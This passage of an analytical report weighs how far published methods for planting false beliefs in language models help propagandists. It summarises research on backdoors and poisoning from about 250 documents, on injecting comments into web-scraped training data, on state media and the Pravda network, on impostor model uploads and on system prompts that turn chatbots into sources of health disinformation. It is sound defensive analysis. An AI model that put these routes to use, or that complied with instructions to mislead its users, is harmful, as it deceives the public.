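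The high belief rate may not carry over to other claims or larger models. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 with 100 training claims and 0.6 with 4,000. A model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90 per cent of the test claims, but it usually cited the prompt when it did, and acted without citing it in at most 20 per cent of cases. A chatbot that says it is relying on "the provided facts" would be poorly suited to spreading propaganda.

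Reinforcement learning could fix that symptom without changing what the model believes. Sutradhar and Roger treat this possibility as a reason to distrust their own measurements. It would matter less to an operator, because users see only the model's replies.

Prompt-conditioned SDF distorts a model's judgments about what exists less than per-fact SDF does. When asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real, the original model gave them a probability of 0.008 on average. The figure was 0.343 for models with one SDF claim each and 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned model. Per-fact SDF can therefore make a model more likely to accept invented things that were absent from its training, which might help an outsider notice the tampering.

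For release decisions, the main difference is that a prompt-conditioned model would let a recipient choose a new falsehood by typing a sentence, with no training skills or further computing for training. Someone who downloads an SDF model gets only the falsehoods it was trained on, such as false claims about cakes.

### When the answer changes but the decision does not

A model can give a false answer almost every time and still not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained matching versions on the true capitals to separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of extra training.

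The direct test compared the probabilities of two endings to a sentence about a country's capital. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models assigned the false capital the higher probability in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases.

The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A simple program has to pick the capital from eight cities on a board. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities. Every city has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the replies. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong reply can't change the result. For the program to pick Berlin over Paris, at least three of the four replies that separate them must match Berlin's pattern, or two if the tie-break favours Berlin.

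False training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Each arrow in the table points from a model with truthful training to the matching model with false training.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test (%) | False capital picked in game (%) | True capital picked in game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
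| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

The program's tolerance for wrong replies explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on 42.4 per cent of boards after false training, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after truthful training. It had learned to complete a sentence with the wrong city, but the error only partly carried over to a differently worded question.

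These results seem to contradict those for SDF, possibly because the training differed. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements from templates, while SDF uses varied documents. Replacing the capital of France also contradicts basic knowledge, and even SDF works poorly on such claims. They didn't test SDF models in the game, so it is unclear how much the variety would help. A method paper that shows only changed answers to direct questions therefore hasn't shown that the falsehood will affect anything else the model does.

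The direct test can also miss damage. After training on half as many false statements, two of the small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the next size up. False training had almost eliminated the smallest model's preference for the truth in these cases, so it passed the test by only a tiny margin.

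Correcting a model's answers didn't always correct its decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements in a model's training with false ones, then trained it on the truth again. The model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons but won only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from random picks. A model trained on the truth throughout won 88.4 per cent after the same correction.

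The corrected model picked a false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so it had not retained the false capitals. But its yes-or-no replies had become almost uninformative. It answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0 per cent of those where it was wrong. The correction had restored the model's ability to state the capital, but not its ability to use that fact in another kind of question.

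This result comes from three runs of one experiment, and its cause is uncertain. When the researchers added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the model still won 82.7 per cent of games after correction. The first experiment also assigned the false capitals in a cycle, giving each country another's capital, which may have confused the model further. Anyone correcting an altered model should still test how it uses the fact, as well as how it answers questions about it.

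### What a model keeps from a false story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts blamed arsonists and claimed more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. According to police, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three of 36 after training on the corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral training. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers with the claim were responses to those prompts. The results varied a lot between the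 three training runs on the false posts, with the claim appearing in five, two and eight of 12 answers.

The models reproduced the story more reliably than the number, with only seven of the 15 answers giving the figure 183 and others giving 133, 18 or 13. To test which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired either the correct count of 24 or the false 183 with either "arrests for arson" or charges over alleged deliberate fires. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3 per cent of answers when they gave 24 and 66.7 per cent when they gave 183. Passages that described charges and gave 183 never led to it. Each combination had only 12 answers, but the difference between the two wordings is large. A fact-checker who searched a chatbot's answers for the false number would therefore miss many of the false accounts.

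The number 183 also continued to affect decisions after the models had mostly stopped giving it. Tian and Rizoiu asked for the number of charges and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. Between an early and a late stage of training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the late models still gave figures that were far too high. Much of that error did not come from the posts, though, since models with neutral training got 68 of 96 wrong.

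### What implanting adds to an instruction

Implanting a falsehood adds very little for writing propaganda (route 1), because the operator can tell a model what to write. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that putting the invented world in a system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims. The prompt holds up poorly when the model is challenged, but this hardly matters because nobody challenges the model before the operator publishes an article. The operator can also correct a bad draft.

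These methods are much better suited to building a chatbot that misinforms its users (route 2). The operator chooses the falsehood, and the model repeats it consistently and supplies details to support it. An SDF model can stay useful on other subjects, unlike the weak copies that get everything a little wrong. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found little loss of general ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. People could rely on such a chatbot for months without seeing an obvious error.

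Even here, the operator could write the falsehood into the chatbot's instructions instead. Implanting has two possible advantages over that.

One advantage is that the claim persists without a visible instruction. It is in the weights, so a user can't expose it by getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions. Most users never see those instructions anyway, so the advantage is small while the operator runs the chatbot. It becomes larger if the operator gives the model away, because people who download it will write their own instructions and some will fine-tune it for their own work. Wang, Griffin and colleagues trained SDF models further on mathematical reasoning and found no drop in belief. Prompt-conditioned SDF lacks this advantage because the claim has to stay in the prompt.

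The other is whether the falsehood survives questioning, and SDF clearly did better on this than the prompts Slocum and colleagues tried. Telling a model to pretend the claim was true worked for direct questions but failed when they asked the model to examine its own reasoning. A model given that instruction was also much less likely than an SDF model to give a false answer when the answer could cause real harm, at least for subtle falsehoods and false versions of earlier events.

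However, these tests were harsher than most conversations, since few people tell a chatbot that its training was false or argue with it for four turns. The untrained model abandoned the claim in more than 99 per cent of Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, but its prompt contained the claim without an instruction to defend it. A real operator would presumably add that instruction.

The advantage is also limited to certain claims. SDF beats a prompt for absurd claims but is itself brittle, while a prompt works just as well for plausible claims until somebody challenges the model. SDF therefore keeps its advantage only for plausible falsehoods, when users persistently challenge the model or other people download it. A false account of who shot down an airliner could be one such falsehood, particularly if the event is too recent for the model to have learned the truth.

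An outsider (route 3) can't apply any of these methods directly, because they too require control of the model. The bushfire experiment is still relevant to that route because the false posts made up only 1.76 per cent of the training text, and an outsider might be able to place similar posts where a developer will collect them.

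## Planting falsehoods in models that other people run

An outsider (route 3) has three ways to change what someone else's chatbot tells people. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider can publish falsehoods there and hope that a developer picks them up. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so an outsider can write false pages for them to find. An outsider can also alter an open-weight model and pass the copy off as genuine, so that other people build products on it. In each case the outsider needs both a technique for making the model wrong and access to something the model depends on, and a published method helps only with the technique.

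### How little text it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as one part in a thousand. Larger models are trained on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which a model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase but otherwise behaves normally.

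The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token of the output is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the rise was over 200.

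Gibberish doesn't deceive anyone, and ordinary users would never type the trigger. The closest political use would be censorship. If somebody made a dissident's name the trigger, a chatbot might produce nonsense whenever a user asked about that person. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and the effect might be weaker because a real name would also appear in clean documents.

The researchers also tested two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text. None of these experiments made a model state a chosen falsehood, and in all of them the researchers assumed that the attacker could already put text into the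 training data.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came closer to disinformation. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their estimate of five dollars to generate 2,000 articles. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, a filter that compared the models' answers with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful ones, though nearly a fifth of its alarms were false.

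The effect was real but small, and here too the researchers put the articles directly into the training set, whereas an attacker would first have to get them included.

### From a web page to the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments under other people's articles and blog posts. A comment reaches the training data only if the page takes comments, the software that extracts text from the page keeps the comment, and the page then passes the developer's filters. The chance for a page picked at random is the product of the three:

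P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of such pages, and the extraction software kept that text 71.9 per cent of the time. The filters came from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the pages, 28.8 per cent passed rules about length, repetition and the like, 40.4 per cent of those passed a check for English, and 47.1 per cent of those passed a quality classifier, so about 5.5 per cent passed all three.

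At that rate, an attacker commenting on random pages would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. They also note that 0.13 per cent of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would reach that figure only by commenting on every page that allows it.

Their estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the chance drops to about 0.03 per cent and the number of pages rises to around 820,000. But an attacker can see which pages take comments and skip the rest. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments sites' bot defences would block. The big developers may also filter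 differently.

The target of 250 may be too low as well. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words. Making a model favour a claim, as a propagandist wants to do, may also take more text than planting a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues pre-trained models on text that included comments favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a sentence favouring that rival a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned the models into assistants, a step called instruction training. The table shows the rise in that preference, in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, when the comments made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

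| Weights in model | Rise after pre-training | Rise left after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, though at lower doses the largest kept closer to a fifth. Commercial models are far bigger than any of these and go through much more training after the first stage, so the trend is discouraging for an attacker.

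The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, came to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. With an inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try almost 8 million pages to place that many comments. In return, the finished model would prefer the favoured company 2.3 percentage points more often.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has a much stronger effect on a model than an outsider's comments in its training data, and the order of training may be part of the reason. Researchers apply SDF to a finished model, whereas the outsider's comments are a small part of the data used at the start, and the developer trains the model further afterwards.

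One result does favour the propagandist. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only 1.2 per cent of the gibberish attacks survived, compared with 65.3 per cent of the claims that one company was better than another. A fluent opinion looks like ordinary web text, so the rewriting model is less likely to remove it.

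### Governments that publish in bulk

A government that controls its country's press can influence training data through published news, without planting comments on other people's web pages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

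Commercial models were apparently trained on state media text too. The researchers gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test on newer models, which completed substantially more.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2 13B on scripted articles and then giving it ordinary instruction training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's output described China as an autocracy, while the retrained model's output rejected that description and referred to a "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese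 text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

The experiment used the 6,400 articles in a concentrated dose, so it doesn't show how much effect they would have if spread through a full training set. It also measured slant in the answers, most of which would be hard to call false statements of fact. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Still, this is the best evidence that anyone outside a developer has, through training data, shifted what commercial models tell people. That shift took the output of a national press rather than a clever method.

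### Pages that a chatbot finds for itself

When a chatbot searches the web, its software adds the pages it finds to the model's input. A false page added this way does not have to get past training-data filters, and its effect does not have to last through later training. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to accept invented evidence as true once it is in their input, although an attacker must first control a channel that delivers it.

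The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. Targeting chatbots in this way is usually called LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors were also citing the sites, so the material can reach models through Wikipedia too.

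In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as repeating it.

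In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the Pravda link to support the claim. The rest mostly warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

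All but a few of the 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions about matters that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

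That test seems too strict. A network that publishes millions of articles will sometimes be the only source on an obscure claim, especially one its own side invented, so flooding the web can exploit a void or create one. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between the two studies. The disagreement matters more for estimating the size of the problem, because a falsehood that appears only when someone asks about it in detail won't reach many people.

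*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes one of the larger audits that followed in 2026, which put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to questions built from Kremlin propaganda agreed with it, and the share was lower for questions built from ordinary news about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

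Other researchers got much higher figures by asking about harder subjects. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which covers only topics with little or no mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front group under European Union sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the group's claims, another 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent refuted them.

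| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's Pravda audit, 2025 | 15 false claims from the network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, some broad, some obscure | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one front group | about 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
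| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Thousands of questions built from Kremlin propaganda | under 10% |

Most of the spread in the auditors' figures probably comes from how they chose their questions, though they also counted slightly different things. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. The low figures look more representative of ordinary questions in English, and the high ones apply to someone who already has an obscure rumour in mind.

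The language of the question also affects which sources an assistant cites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 per cent cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation.

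Grooming doesn't explain it either. Russian state media make up a large part of what a search in Russian finds, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Most of the others went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the vote, as it might have in a coordinated campaign. The answers were also generally factual, so they exposed voters to state sources more than to plain falsehoods.

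Chatbots also repeat falsehoods that nobody wrote for them. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, on all subjects and from all sources. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated such claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at more than 28 per cent in January 2026. The objections to NewsGuard's choice of questions may apply here too. But if the figures are even roughly right, a claim that spreads widely among people has a fair chance of reaching chatbots without further effort.

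### A copy passed off as the original

Outsiders have much more control when they alter a model's weights, because they train the model that someone else then uses. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, demonstrated this in 2023 for Mithril Security, a French company. They edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer on one subject. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Its other answers stayed normal, and standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h".

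The demonstration showed that a host would accept such a model, but not that anyone would be fooled by it, because the page carried a warning that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Huynh told reporters, in another passage kept by the AI Incident Database, that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew about the tampering and that real use was unlikely.

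An attacker today could do better with SDF than with editing. Anyone who has the genuine release can detect altered weights by comparing the files, but that check fails if the attacker presents the model as a new or improved version, which *PoisonGPT* (2025), from the security company Barracuda, describes as the more likely approach. Barracuda also noted in September 2025 that there was still no confirmed case of an attacker releasing a poisoned model to the public.

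Hugging Face responded in 2023 that deceptive content broke its rules and that its moderators would deal with it. A spokesperson agreed that models needed closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. Safer formats can stop a download from running hidden code, but they don't protect against a false fact in the weights, which people can find only by asking the model about the right subject.

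Impostor repositories still get onto Hugging Face. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* describes a 2026 case in which one installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and security researchers found six more with nearly identical code. The criminals wanted money and had no interest in a model's output, but a propagandist could use the same kind of disguise.

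### Whether access or technique holds attackers back

For training data, access is the harder part. Anthropic, a partner in the 250-document study, made this point when it defended publishing the result. An attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page would enter the training set could make that page longer, so knowing the exact number of documents needed is of limited use.

To test whether better wording helps false claims get through, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments containing such claims, run them through the extraction and filtering software, and revise them over several rounds based on what had survived. The revisions brought no significant improvement, and most comments failed for reasons that rewording couldn't change. One comment that got through claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, so the filters evidently don't check facts.

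Buying advertisements didn't work. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because a browser loads the advertisement only when a person opens the page. Wording the falsehood better would not solve this problem.

Technique hardly matters when someone has full access to a model. Yang and colleagues cite an incident in May 2025 in which a single employee changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and millions of users got politically biased answers without anyone retraining the model.

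A published method might help an outsider who can already get large amounts of text into training data, such as a state with its own media. The state could spread a claim across many kinds of document, as SDF does. It is unknown whether this would work, because SDF researchers trained on their documents in one concentrated batch, while the state's documents would make up a tiny part of a developer's training text. The Pravda network copies existing articles, which suggests that its operators are relying on volume.

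Methods for changing weights are most useful to someone who wants to pass off an altered model as the genuine one. If a ready-made altered model already held a falsehood they wanted to spread, they could skip the training. They would still need developers to choose their copy over the genuine model, which is free and comes from a well-known source.

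## Checking what an attacker can already get by asking

Someone who wants a false news article can ask a chatbot to write one. This takes far less work than retraining a model or slipping text into a developer's training data, so it is the baseline for measuring marginal uplift.

A published method should be compared with what an attacker can already get by asking an existing language model. The usual mistake is to compare it with no AI at all. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives prices for the comparison with no AI. A Chinese content service charges about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day cost about $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini could write the same amount for 30 cents, and the open-weight model Llama 3 could do it on a rented machine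 for about $9. A paper on a new way to make models wrong could truthfully report a similar saving, but the saving would come from using a language model at all, which anyone could do without the paper.

### What older models wrote on request

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests in *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They asked ten models for news articles supporting 20 false stories from fact-checkers. Each request included a headline, either alone or with a paragraph of background, and they collected 1,200 articles. Getting that many from ChatGPT would have cost about $10. The largest version of GPT-3 and the open-weight model Vicuna never refused or attached a warning. Falcon, the most cautious of the seven models whose articles people rated, refused 35 of 120 requests, while ChatGPT refused three.

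In *Generating and Analyzing Tweet-Style Disinformation with LLMs*, Shalan, Ernst and Hopfgartner (2025) gave 24 false claims about health and politics to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna and WizardLM, with four wordings for each claim. Of the 288 replies, 68.4 per cent supported the claim and about a quarter were refusals. Three of the four wordings were meant to get around safeguards, but the plain wording worked about as well as the best of them, so the rate for plain requests alone was probably no lower. The same models supported true claims in 86 per cent of replies, which suggests that they mostly wrote whatever the request described. One researcher labelled all the replies, and all three models are now out of date.

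Models will also adapt a false story to its readers. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) paired six false stories, including the claim that the Bucha massacre in Ukraine was staged, with seven audiences, such as parents, students and European conservatives. Six models produced 2,268 texts. Google's Gemma refused about 65 per cent of the requests, while GPT-4o refused at most 1 per cent and wrote some of the best articles.

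Specifying an audience made refusals slightly rarer. Zugecova and colleagues report refusal rates of 5.2 per cent with no audience, 4.5 per cent with a named one and 3.5 per cent with a detailed description. These seem to be shares of all the texts, because they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13 per cent. As a share of each kind of request, refusals fell from about 16 per cent with no audience to between 10 and 11 per cent with a detailed description.

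Williams and colleagues tested 13 models with DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for the news items, fake account profiles, posts and replies that somebody would need for a whole campaign to disrupt a British election. Half of the requests concern voting, such as those for posts giving a false polling date, and half concern members of Parliament. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the test. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless questions about elections.

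The other ten models didn't necessarily lie knowingly. Many of the requests look innocent, such as one for the profile of a left-wing resident of some town, and a model may have no way to check whether a polling date has moved. Williams and colleagues don't argue that a model should necessarily refuse such requests. Whether the model recognised a claim as false hardly matters for the baseline, because an operator can use the post either way.

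The texts were good enough for an attacker to use. Williams and colleagues showed each of 2,340 people in Britain a mix of texts, half by one model and half by human writers. Participants judged Llama 3's texts to be human-written 62 per cent of the time, more often than they did the human texts shown alongside them.

### What current models write on request

All those models are at least two years old, and developers have since worked on refusals. The broadest recent measurement is *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at pattrn.ai, a company that monitors media outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Each week they take harmful claims from those sources, drop any that a fact-check finds true, and ask 17 models to write social media posts promoting the rest. They word each request in four ways, from a bare request for a post to one that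 casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. No version mentions disinformation or the claim's source.

In the July 2026 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on the claim at full strength in 9 per cent of its replies, while Ministral 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, did so in 91 per cent. Mistral's small models made the claim worse by adding invented details in more than 60 per cent of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on the claim in 44.5 per cent of replies, toned it down in another 35.4 per cent, and never made it worse. The bare request got the most compliance overall, so an operator with no skill at wording requests is at no disadvantage.

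These figures are hard to interpret for three reasons. Some of the claims are predictions or slanted opinions rather than falsehoods, such as the claim that Ukraine cannot win. Some cautious models avoid political posts in general, including harmless ones. And all but one of the Chinese models became much less willing to write a post when a well-founded claim criticised China, so models don't always refuse because a claim is inaccurate.

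An average across models would be the wrong baseline because an attacker can choose the model. One that complies nine times in ten is free to download. If it writes too poorly, the attacker can switch to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is far stronger and complied about 62 per cent of the time, and can ask again after a refusal.

Results for health claims are similar. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues sent each of six public chatbots 30 plain requests for health disinformation (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). The requests covered six topics, including the claims that vaccines cause autism and that sunscreen causes cancer. They did not count a reply as disinformation if it corrected the claim or carried a clear warning. The last column of the table shows results from a 2023 study that used the same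 kind of request on earlier versions or related models.

| Chatbot | Disinformation in 2025 (of 30 requests) | Any disinformation in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | Yes |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | No |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | Yes |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | No |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | Yes |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | Not tested |

ChatGPT and Gemini improved, but Copilot went from refusing every plain request to granting almost half of them. Copilot and ChatGPT both run on OpenAI's models, so their difference may come partly from the filters and instructions each company adds. Gemini's perfect score applies only to the plain requests. When Modi and colleagues disguised the requests, Gemini produced disinformation in response to nearly all of them, while ChatGPT and Claude still produced none.

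Not every chatbot will write whatever it is asked to, and an attacker who uses only Claude may get very little. But the baseline depends on the best model that complies, and in each of these studies at least one model complied with most requests.

### Turning a chatbot with instructions alone

An operator who wants a chatbot that misinforms its users (route 2) can also start by asking. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested five general models without training them further: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta. They wrote standing instructions telling each model to answer health questions incorrectly and to sound scientific and authoritative, then asked it ten questions, twice each.

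Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the models gave disinformation every time, and Claude gave it in 8 of 20 answers. The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility. They also cited invented references to reputable sources, according to the University of South Australia (2025), where some of the researchers work.

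The public can build these chatbots too. Modi and colleagues made a prototype in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people create and share customised versions of ChatGPT. They also found publicly available tools there that were already giving out health disinformation.

Instructing a model to lie is the direct alternative to implanting a false belief by training. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) needs a training run for each set of claims, on a model that the operator can train. Written instructions covered ten unrelated questions at once and worked on closed models as well as an open one, and an operator can change the falsehood by editing a sentence. A paper that presents SDF as a new way to build a lying chatbot should therefore compare it with a chatbot that has been told to lie.

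Modi and colleagues counted single answers, so their result doesn't show how the chatbots would have responded to a user who kept arguing. Implanted beliefs would probably hold up better than instructions to pretend, which broke down under close questioning in tests by Slocum and colleagues. But a worried parent who asks whether vaccines are safe may never question the answer.

The five models also date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse instructions of this kind more often. The better scores that Modi and colleagues later recorded for ChatGPT and Gemini don't show whether newer models do, because the tests used the companies' own chatbots with default settings, where an outsider can't write the standing instructions. Repeating the 2025 experiment on current models would be inexpensive, and we would learn more from it about how useful SDF is to an attacker than from another test of SDF.

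### Whether knowing the truth makes a better liar

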